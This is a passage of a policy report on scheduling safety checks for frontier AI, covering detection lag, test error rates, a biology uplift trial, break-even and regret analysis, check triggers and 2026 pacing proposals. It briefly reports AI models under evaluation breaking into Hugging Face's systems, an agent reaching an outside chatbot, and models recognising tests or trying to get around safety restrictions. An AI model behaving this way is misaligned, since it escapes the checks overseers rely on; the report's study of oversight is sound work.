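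Estimates of the loss vary even more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The other extreme is everyone's death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* explains that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so the loss of all 340 million or so Americans would come to about $3.4 quadrillion, over three million times the $1 billion threshold.

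Nobody seems to have measured remaining control, the share of the harm that is still preventable. An analyst can't work this out from OpenAI's 35-second cut-off, which is only a speed. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to withdraw them even if they turn out to harm learning. This is plausible, but it is a guess, as are most figures for remaining control.

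There is more evidence on the quality of tests, though it rarely comes as a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate.

### How detection lags behind capability

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how testers track a danger that grows as AI improves. The model puts all dangers on one scale of severity, from 0 to 10 in the examples. Testers run tests at many levels and take the most severe danger detected as their estimate. In the model, tests can miss a danger but never give false positives, so the estimate never exceeds the true severity.

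How far it falls short depends on the detection rate *k*, which is higher when good tests cover the scale more densely. If *k* is constant, the chance that testers have not yet noticed a model crossing a threshold is

e^(−*kx*),

where *x* is how far past the threshold the model has gone. The average gap between the true danger and the detected danger settles at 1/*k*.

Sensitivity therefore depends on how far a model is past the threshold. With *k* at 0.5, testers catch 39 percent of models one step past the threshold and 63 percent of models two steps past. With *k* at 2, they catch 86 and 98 percent. An analyst who puts a sensitivity of 80 percent into a formula should say how dangerous a model has to be for that figure to hold.

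The table gives results for a threshold of 5 when the danger rises by one step per period until it reaches 10. Most of these results are in the paper, and the rest follow from its formula.

| Detection rate | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Below 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
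| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

The delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it excludes crossings that testers never notice. A regulator who judged a testing programme by how quickly it had caught past dangers could overlook the dangers it had missed.

More testing brings diminishing returns. Doubling *k* from 0.5 to 1 reduces the average gap from 2 steps to 1, and doubling it again reduces the gap by only another half step. Coverage also matters, because strong tests that stop just past the threshold miss about as many crossings as weak tests that cover the whole scale. If the threshold lies beyond the range the tests cover, the chance of missing the crossing is above 80 percent.

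Bova and colleagues blame the lag mainly on competition and on uncertainty about how fast dangers grow. In their simulation of a competitive market, developers pay for good tests at first and then cut back. Estimates improve for a while, then fall far behind just after models pass the threshold, when everyone has learned to trust the estimates. Rapid progress leaves less time to build tests and fewer intermediate models to learn from. Developers under deadline pressure may also explain away a warning as a false alarm, which makes prompt detection useless.

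One recommendation is to divide a limited budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who look only near the frontier fall further behind each time they underestimate it. If they test only for the severe danger threshold, they don't see models approaching it and may conclude from negative results that there is plenty of time. Starting late makes testing harder because testers have to build the same coverage in less time, with less idea of where to look.

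The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that detection rates were too hard to infer from them. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it overstates the benefit of more testing.

### One test can err in both directions

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, show how hard it is to rule out either false alarms or missed dangers. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can discover new weaknesses in software, so they give it code with a known weakness to exploit. The model may remember the weakness from its training data or look it up online, and either would raise a false alarm about its ability to discover new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but real attackers have the internet, so the test may then miss a danger.

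Their remedy starts from the decision, as does the earlier rule of naming the result that would change it. Testers then establish which attackers and targets matter, which abilities would make the critical difference, and what level of ability is dangerous. They should agree on that level before testing, because people who already know the results can argue for whichever level gives the answer they want.

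The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, reports that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. It calls quantitative risk assessment an open area of research, and says that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. When a model can recognise that it is being tested, a pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

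### What strong evidence costs

In biology, a test score can be far from the danger it is meant to measure. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with a language model did much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The study was fairly small, with 10 participants on the written tasks and 47 on the coding tasks.

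Neither result shows that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

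The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

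This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it is still weak because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling would require almost 900 participants. The trial's 153 participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

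With these figures, the trial can serve as a check in the running example, with a statistically significant result as the flag and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If a dangerous model is one that triples a novice's odds, a non-significant result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from the prior of 5 percent to 1.5 percent. If a dangerous model is one that doubles the odds, the probability falls only to 3.4 percent.

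The evidence also came late. The trial began on 26 June 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time the models that participants used at the start were at least about eight months old. Even the newest model, which arrived in the trial's last week, was six months old. Hong and colleagues point out that biology-specific tools have since become better at analysing genetic sequences, one of the main things the models in the trial got wrong.

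With no delay, a check like this would be worth 3.2 if tripling the odds is dangerous, or 1.3 if doubling them is. A developer should wait for the check only if the delay would cost less than 41 percent of the model's value in the first case, or 23 percent in the second. An eight-month delay would probably cost more than that for most frontier models.

A trial like this is more useful for calibrating quick tests, which developers can then run on every new model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes estimating the expected harm from misuse by building scenarios, separating the harm AI would add from the harm that would happen anyway, and using indicators such as benchmark scores to set the numbers. This trial provides data on the step from benchmark scores to harm. It suggests that biology benchmarks overstated how much mid-2025 models could help novices, though it didn't test how much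 they could help trained biologists.

In a survey that accompanied the trial, experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a large effect that the trial did not find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range, though some of that may have been conformity. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. Forecasts like this could help turn a laboratory result into a prior.

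### Should probabilities drive the decision at all?

Collingridge would have objected to these calculations. In *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that people make decisions about new technologies in ignorance. They cannot even list everything that might happen, let alone give each outcome a probability, so a calculation gives them false confidence. He proposed that they instead expect mistakes and prefer decisions whose errors show up quickly and are easy to correct. They should also favor technologies that they can still control, that leave other options open, and that do little damage if the decision turns out to be wrong.

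Kaivanto (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. He argues that nobody can credibly identify the losses from misclassifying a general-purpose model, because it has so many possible uses. If that is right, nobody can credibly assign a figure like the running example's loss of 100 to a real general-purpose model.

Bayesians reply that a developer relies on a probability even if it refuses to state one. A developer that releases the system in the running example acts as though the chance of danger were below 9.1 percent. Stating the probability at least lets other people dispute it.

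Collingridge's advice to choose what is easy to correct corresponds to high remaining control in this calculation. The advice doesn't specify how much benefit to give up for that control, but the calculation can be used to estimate it. In the earlier example of releasing first and withdrawing later, a hosted model with 80 percent control was worth 8.5, and publishing the weights was worth 4.5. Hosting is therefore better as long as it gives up less than about 42 percent of the benefit.

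This reply seems right about the dangers people can name, but it is much weaker for unforeseen ones. An analyst can set aside some probability for "something else", but nobody can estimate a test's sensitivity for a harm that nobody has thought of. For that part of the risk, Collingridge's rule is better guidance than any calculation. Winter and Bullock likewise prefer preparation to prediction.

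### Break-even analysis and ranges

Break-even analysis, one of the methods Gibson and Tang consider, does not need precise estimates, as the worked comparison showed with its 78 percent figure for remaining control. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) illustrates the method with a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The government expected costs of $546 million to $620 million but could measure only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. The rule was justified only if the benefits the government could not measure, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, were worth at least the difference.

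Take the check with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and suppose it costs 1. For a developer who would otherwise go ahead, its net value at a prior of *p* is

80*p* − (1 − *p*) − 1 = 81*p* − 2,

which is positive above a prior of about 2.5 percent. For a developer who would otherwise stop, the check pays up to about 28 percent. So people whose priors are 4 and 20 percent can agree to run it, although they disagree about whether the system should go ahead without it.

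An analyst with a break-even probability may be tempted to declare that the true probability is obviously on the convenient side. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, and for comparable cases in which someone has already put a value on the same thing. If neither is available, the agency should say what information is missing and that the check is justified if the probability of danger is at least 2.5 percent.

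The check has a net value of 2.05 at a prior of 5 percent. The table changes one input at a time, over invented ranges, to show which missing information matters most.

| Input | Range | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% to 10% | −1.0 to 5.1 |
| Loss | 50 to 200 | 0.05 to 5.6 |
| Sensitivity | 50% to 95% | 0.6 to 2.8 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% to 2% | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| Remaining control | 40% to 100% | −0.4 to 2.1 |

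When the inputs are changed one at a time, only the prior and remaining control could make this check a mistake, so those two are worth researching before deciding whether to run it. Changing several inputs at once can reveal other problems. If the sensitivity is 50 percent and the false-alarm rate is 30 percent, the developer should ignore a flag, so the check wastes money.

For a single decision like this one, an analyst who thinks the prior is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent can use the average, 5 percent. The range matters when deciding whether to find out more.

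### Worst cases and robust choices

Some analysts prefer not to use a prior. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that Sunstein, whom critics of AI regulation often cite, accepts "a large margin of safety" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its probability. It contrasts his view with that of McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating existential risk now because doing so would delay AI's benefits.

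In the running example, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad always means stopping, because even an excellent check might miss something. This rule gives the same answer for every technology that could cause a disaster, so it isn't much help.

Minimax regret distinguishes better between options. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The table again assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a cost of 1, and averages over the test's errors.

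| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead unchecked | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Check with 80% sensitivity | 8 | −21 | 21 |
| Check with 95% sensitivity | 8 | −6 | 6 |

Under this rule, the developer should rely on the check only if its sensitivity is above 91 percent, and should otherwise stop. The calculation doesn't use a prior probability of danger, which is convenient when experts disagree about that probability. But the threshold would be the same even if everyone agreed that the probability was one in a million. Like the guarantee behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits, the rule makes most sense when the worst case is realistic.

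Robust decision making, a method developed mainly at the US research organisation RAND, relies little on probabilities. The analyst starts with a plan, simulates it under many combinations of assumptions, and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The analyst then changes the plan to cope with those conditions and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well under almost all the combinations, even if it is rarely the best.

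Gan tests rules for pacing AI under ten models of how safety research works. Rules that move computing power into safety research early work most consistently. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause devoted to safety work lowers it by 21 to 68 points. Rules that delay development late are less reliable. They help if safety research becomes more productive as models or computing power grow, or if the danger continues after the period of rapid progress, so the case for a late delay depends on defending such claims.

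The same approach can settle a choice between two stages. In the worked comparison, the check after training gained 2.05 and the check before release gained 1.72 with 70 percent control. If control could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, checking after training gains at most about 0.5 less than the better option, while checking before release could gain 1.1 less. A developer who has no idea where control falls in that range therefore has a reason to check after training.

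### When a huge loss makes every check look worthwhile

The largest of these inputs can outweigh all the others. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person in the United States, and that spending 5 percent of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk could be justified. The country gave up about 4 percent of national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of about 0.3 percent.

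The sums are a reasonable guide to the overall budget, but they can justify almost any individual check. A check that removed a thousandth of that 1 percent risk would be worth $100 per person, or $34 billion for the whole country. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so an advocate could claim it for nearly any test. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns policymakers against what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", which is letting a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictate a decision.

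One protection is to compare the check with stopping as well as with going ahead unchecked. Suppose the loss in the worked comparison were 1,000 instead of 100. All four checks would then be better than going ahead unchecked, by amounts ranging from 9 after release to 32 after training. Even the weak check before training, which lost 0.5 in the original table, would appear to gain 13. But going ahead unchecked would now be worth −40.5, so a developer who ran the best check would still expect to lose about 8.5 and would do better not to build the system.

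A huge potential loss is a reason to stop, or to use a much better check. If stopping is worth 0, a check is worth at most the benefit it makes possible, which is no more than 10 here, however large the loss. With a loss of 1 million and a 5 percent prior probability that the system is dangerous, a clean result would justify going ahead only if the check missed fewer than about one dangerous system in 5,000. No evaluation of a frontier model has been shown to be nearly that reliable.

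This protection doesn't help a regulator who can order a check but can't stop a system unless the check flags it. For that regulator, the alternative to a weak check is an unchecked release, so a large potential loss does make the check valuable. The regulator should then ask for evidence that the check would catch the danger in question, and compare it with other checks that would cost the same. A large potential loss raises the value of all of them, so the regulator can't use it to choose among them.

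If an analyst counts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as a reason to run a check, they should also count a one-in-a-million chance that the delay prevents someone from averting a different disaster as a reason not to. When both probabilities are invented, the analyst can't use them to decide whether to run the check. A specific account of how the harm would happen can justify choosing one side, if somebody has tested at least one step of it.

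## Turning the calculation into a schedule of checks

A developer that decides what to do only after seeing a test result can adjust its estimates until they justify a release. Writing a decision rule in advance makes this harder. The rule has to specify what triggers a check, how often the check recurs, which results stop the next step, and who may lift the stop.

### From a break-even point to a rule

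For a developer that would otherwise go ahead, the check with a sensitivity of 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a cost of 1 is worth running when the probability of danger is above about 2.5 percent.

Suppose a model has just passed this check, which lowered the probability from 5 to 1.2 percent. The developer then updates the model every month. Each update is a new decision with the usual gain of 10 and loss of 100, and adds half a percentage point to the probability of danger. The first two updates bring it to 1.7 and 2.2 percent and the third to 2.7 percent, so the next check is due at the third update. If each update added two points, the developer should check every one. (This counts only the benefit for the update itself. A result that also informs later updates would justify checking a little sooner.)

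If the test's errors were independent, a second clean result would, by the same arithmetic, lower the probability to 0.6 percent and allow a longer gap before the next check. But a test that missed a danger once will probably miss it again, so the developer should keep the interval fixed or change the test.

A flag raises the probability of danger from 2.7 percent to about 18 percent. This is about twice the 9.1 percent threshold, so a flag should stop the update.

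The rule for lifting a stop needs as much care. If one clean retest lifts the stop and the developer may retest as often as it likes, a dangerous system has a 67 percent chance of being cleared within five independent retests. The outcome also depends on who decides. Suppose a repair lowers the probability from 18 to 12 percent. A company that bears half of the loss would lift the stop, because its threshold is 16.7 percent, while a regulator that counts the whole loss would keep it in place.

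### Options that nobody uses

Waiting is worth less under a rule that never specifies when to act, because legislators may not act on what they learn. In the earlier example of a law that costs society 2, waiting for the truth was worth 3.9 if remaining control was 80 percent, compared with 3 for passing the law now. That assumed legislators would act once they knew of the danger. Otherwise, waiting is better only if the chance that they act is above 77 percent. The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock suggest raise this chance, because the legislators have already voted.

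Companies can leave the same gap. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check, so no measurement can yet trigger it.

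### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Earliest use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses capable models that need little computing |
| Measured capability | During training | Tests lag behind, and developers can game them |
| Elapsed time | Any stage | Too slow when progress speeds up |
| Change of use | Before staff use | Misses dangers inside the sandbox |

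Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is attractive for scheduling checks because a developer can estimate it before spending anything. A common legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first phase of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

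This is strong evidence against relying on that threshold alone. In the worked comparison, the check after training gained 2.05. If the trigger covered only two models in five, regardless of how dangerous they were, the average gain would fall to 0.82. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold could cover the most capable systems and exclude those just behind them. But *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

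Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. That would trigger checks on a larger number of harmless models, but many false alarms are acceptable because the trigger leads only to a check. The check with a sensitivity of 0.8, for example, is worth running if more than about 2.5 percent of the systems that trigger it are dangerous. The larger problem is that any fixed threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress.

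Measured capability is closer to the danger. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

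Radar Digital gives figures from Anthropic in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions for the scores varied. Still, the Claude results show that a trigger based only on loss could miss a large change. Such a trigger would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create new risks.

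Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to verify. It suits changes outside the model, such as a new way for users to get more out of it. OpenAI makes some allowance for such changes by treating a single measurement of capability as a lower bound. But a fixed interval does not adjust when progress suddenly accelerates. Radar Digital reports that, by METR's estimate, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although measures of capability have not sped up as much. An interval chosen for the earlier pace could now be too long.

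That estimate could also serve as a change-of-use trigger for a check, as could the first use by staff, a new connection to the internet or the publication of weights. Such changes are often commitments, so a check at that point comes while the developer can still refuse to make them. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still under evaluation, so there was no change of use to trigger a check.

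A good schedule combines several triggers, and a check is due when the first of them occurs. The date of the first check can depend on compute, and capability tests during training can bring it forward. Each change in how the model is used needs a check, whatever the earlier results were. A maximum interval between checks covers anything the other triggers miss. An incident should also trigger a check, since it is direct evidence that an earlier estimate was wrong.

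### What the published rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its 2025 text calls for a full risk assessment at least before a company places a model on the market. Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development, users' access, computing power at run time, or the tools available to the model. Under the Code, a single check before release is therefore not enough, but each company sets its own trigger points and has to describe and justify them.

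OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, puts the main check before deployment. The company first runs a suite of inexpensive tests, with score levels fixed beforehand. It also uses expert attacks on the model and expensive outside evaluations to validate the findings. This division is sensible because false alarms are tolerable in the inexpensive tests, which serve as a trigger. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that a model had crossed it.

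OpenAI's reviews in November 2026 add detail on the stages. 日本時事新聞 reports that before staff use a new model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around safety restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, the company runs a wider set of tests, brings in outside testers for the most capable models, and rechecks the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use.

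OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards at an earlier stage when the danger is more severe. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. This agrees with the stage formula, since an early check is most valuable when the possible loss is large and much of it could happen before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but its leadership, which also answers for commercial results, can reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions.

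In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest model intended for release, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent reached an outside chatbot, and used the time to find the cause and add barriers in two independent layers. These pauses show that OpenAI will act on bad news, but they are weaker evidence about its rules, because a company can stop after an incident without having set the trigger or the conditions for restarting beforehand.

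Anthropic places more weight on regular reporting and outside observers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) recommends that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so they can see evidence that the public cannot. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. An observer with this access could verify whether a trigger had been met, but a report would lead to a stop only if someone had already agreed which finding required one.

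None of these rules comes with a calculation like the one in the worked comparison. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but its criteria for accepting a risk rely on "holistic judgment" and give no probability at which it would stop and no error rates for its tests. This is understandable given how poor the estimates are, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company has put its checks at the right stages. Publishing even a rough break-even figure for remaining control would help.

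### The 2026 debate on pacing

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). These tools would create an option to slow development without settling when to use it.

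AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with four options for US regulation:

| Option | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies can prepare training data in advance |
| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Publication may discourage companies from using their best methods |
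| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, for example with a limit of 1% a month | The estimates are subjective |

The project would start with the simplest option, then use one of the two middle options, and work towards the risk ceiling. The ceiling is closest to the calculation in this report's earlier examples because it restricts a company only when slowing down reduces risk. It also rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design.

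The proposed monthly ceiling of 1 percent per company does not limit total risk, which also depends on how long the transition lasts. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the total reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. The project's target for total risk is also 40 percent, and it assumes the transition would take 18 months at full speed. But the ceiling is meant to slow the transition. If the transition took 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. The project expects less risk early on, which would lower the total, but a regulator still needs a limit on risk over the whole period.

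Auditing how companies divide their computing power is easier than auditing risk, but still not easy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every task that uses computing power. They conclude that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the possible error is larger than the 5 percent that the table's example leaves for improving capabilities. A less severe limit, such as the 20 percent in one of Dean and Larsen's examples, would be easier to enforce.

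In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers can study capable agents. This argument about where evidence comes from is persuasive for problems that today's models already show.

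Still, none of Amodei's three steps specifies a measurement that would make companies slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further by proposing legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but it rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Nesov, Anthropic's voluntary measures include delaying a training run until January 2027, a decision at the stage when control is greatest.

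In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies most directly to lifting a stop, because a company may know best which test to run but has a large financial interest in deciding that the danger has passed.

### Does slowing down matter most late in development?

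The AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is worth most late in the transition to superhuman AI, because moving too quickly is more dangerous then and the AI systems available for safety research are more capable. It therefore criticises fixed shares of computing power for adding most of their delay at lower levels of capability.

The argument is strongest if the time available for delay is limited. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a country acting alone cannot slow down for long and should choose carefully when to do so. The argument is weaker if much of the danger comes earlier or if early research protects later models, as in Gan's baseline, where a pause at the start was best.

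Saving the delay for later also risks never using it. Under Gan's assumptions most favorable to waiting, a pause at the best later date lowered the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. If missing the later date means never pausing, waiting is better only if the later pause is at least 94 percent likely to happen. The AI Futures Project notes that a government might change its mind, or that people might not agree that AI has passed a milestone until it has reached a more dangerous one.

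The project's milestone for starting aggressive pacing would be hard to recognise. The project is confident that such pacing should start roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. That preference is hypothetical, and a company has reasons not to admit it. If the transition takes 18 months at full speed and officials need six months to agree that it has begun, they will have lost a third of the time.

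Slowing down late is therefore a reasonable way to use a limited amount of delay, but it is a poor reason to put off writing the rule. Members of the project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but all favor trying a moderate slowdown now, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research. A trial would let auditors practise while mistakes do little harm. It would also make a later slowdown more likely, which the calculation shows is worth more than timing it perfectly.

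### A reviewer's list

Someone reviewing a proposed rule for checks can ask five questions.

1. **Which result changes the decision?** The rule should give a score or an observable event, and the step that it stops. If the reviewer cannot invent a result that would delay the release, the check has no value for that release. The rule should also limit retests.
2. **How much control remains when the result arrives?** The reviewer should count the time from the trigger to an effective stop, including the time for people to agree, and ask what the model could do or who could copy it in the meantime.
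3. **Does the evidence arrive in time?** A laboratory trial that takes eight months cannot inform a release planned for next month. The developer should then use a quicker test, postpone the release or assign the trial to a later model.
4. **Who bears the cost of a false alarm?** If one company pays for the delay while its rivals continue, it will want a test that rarely flags anything. A common rule reduces that pressure. The reviewer should also check that whoever may lift the stop would bear enough of the loss if the alarm turned out to be correct, or answers to someone who would.
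5. **When does someone revisit the rule?** It needs a fixed date as well as events that bring the date forward, such as an incident or a sudden fall in the computing needed for a given capability. Any relaxation should apply only to later models, so that a company cannot rewrite the rule to release the model that has just failed it.
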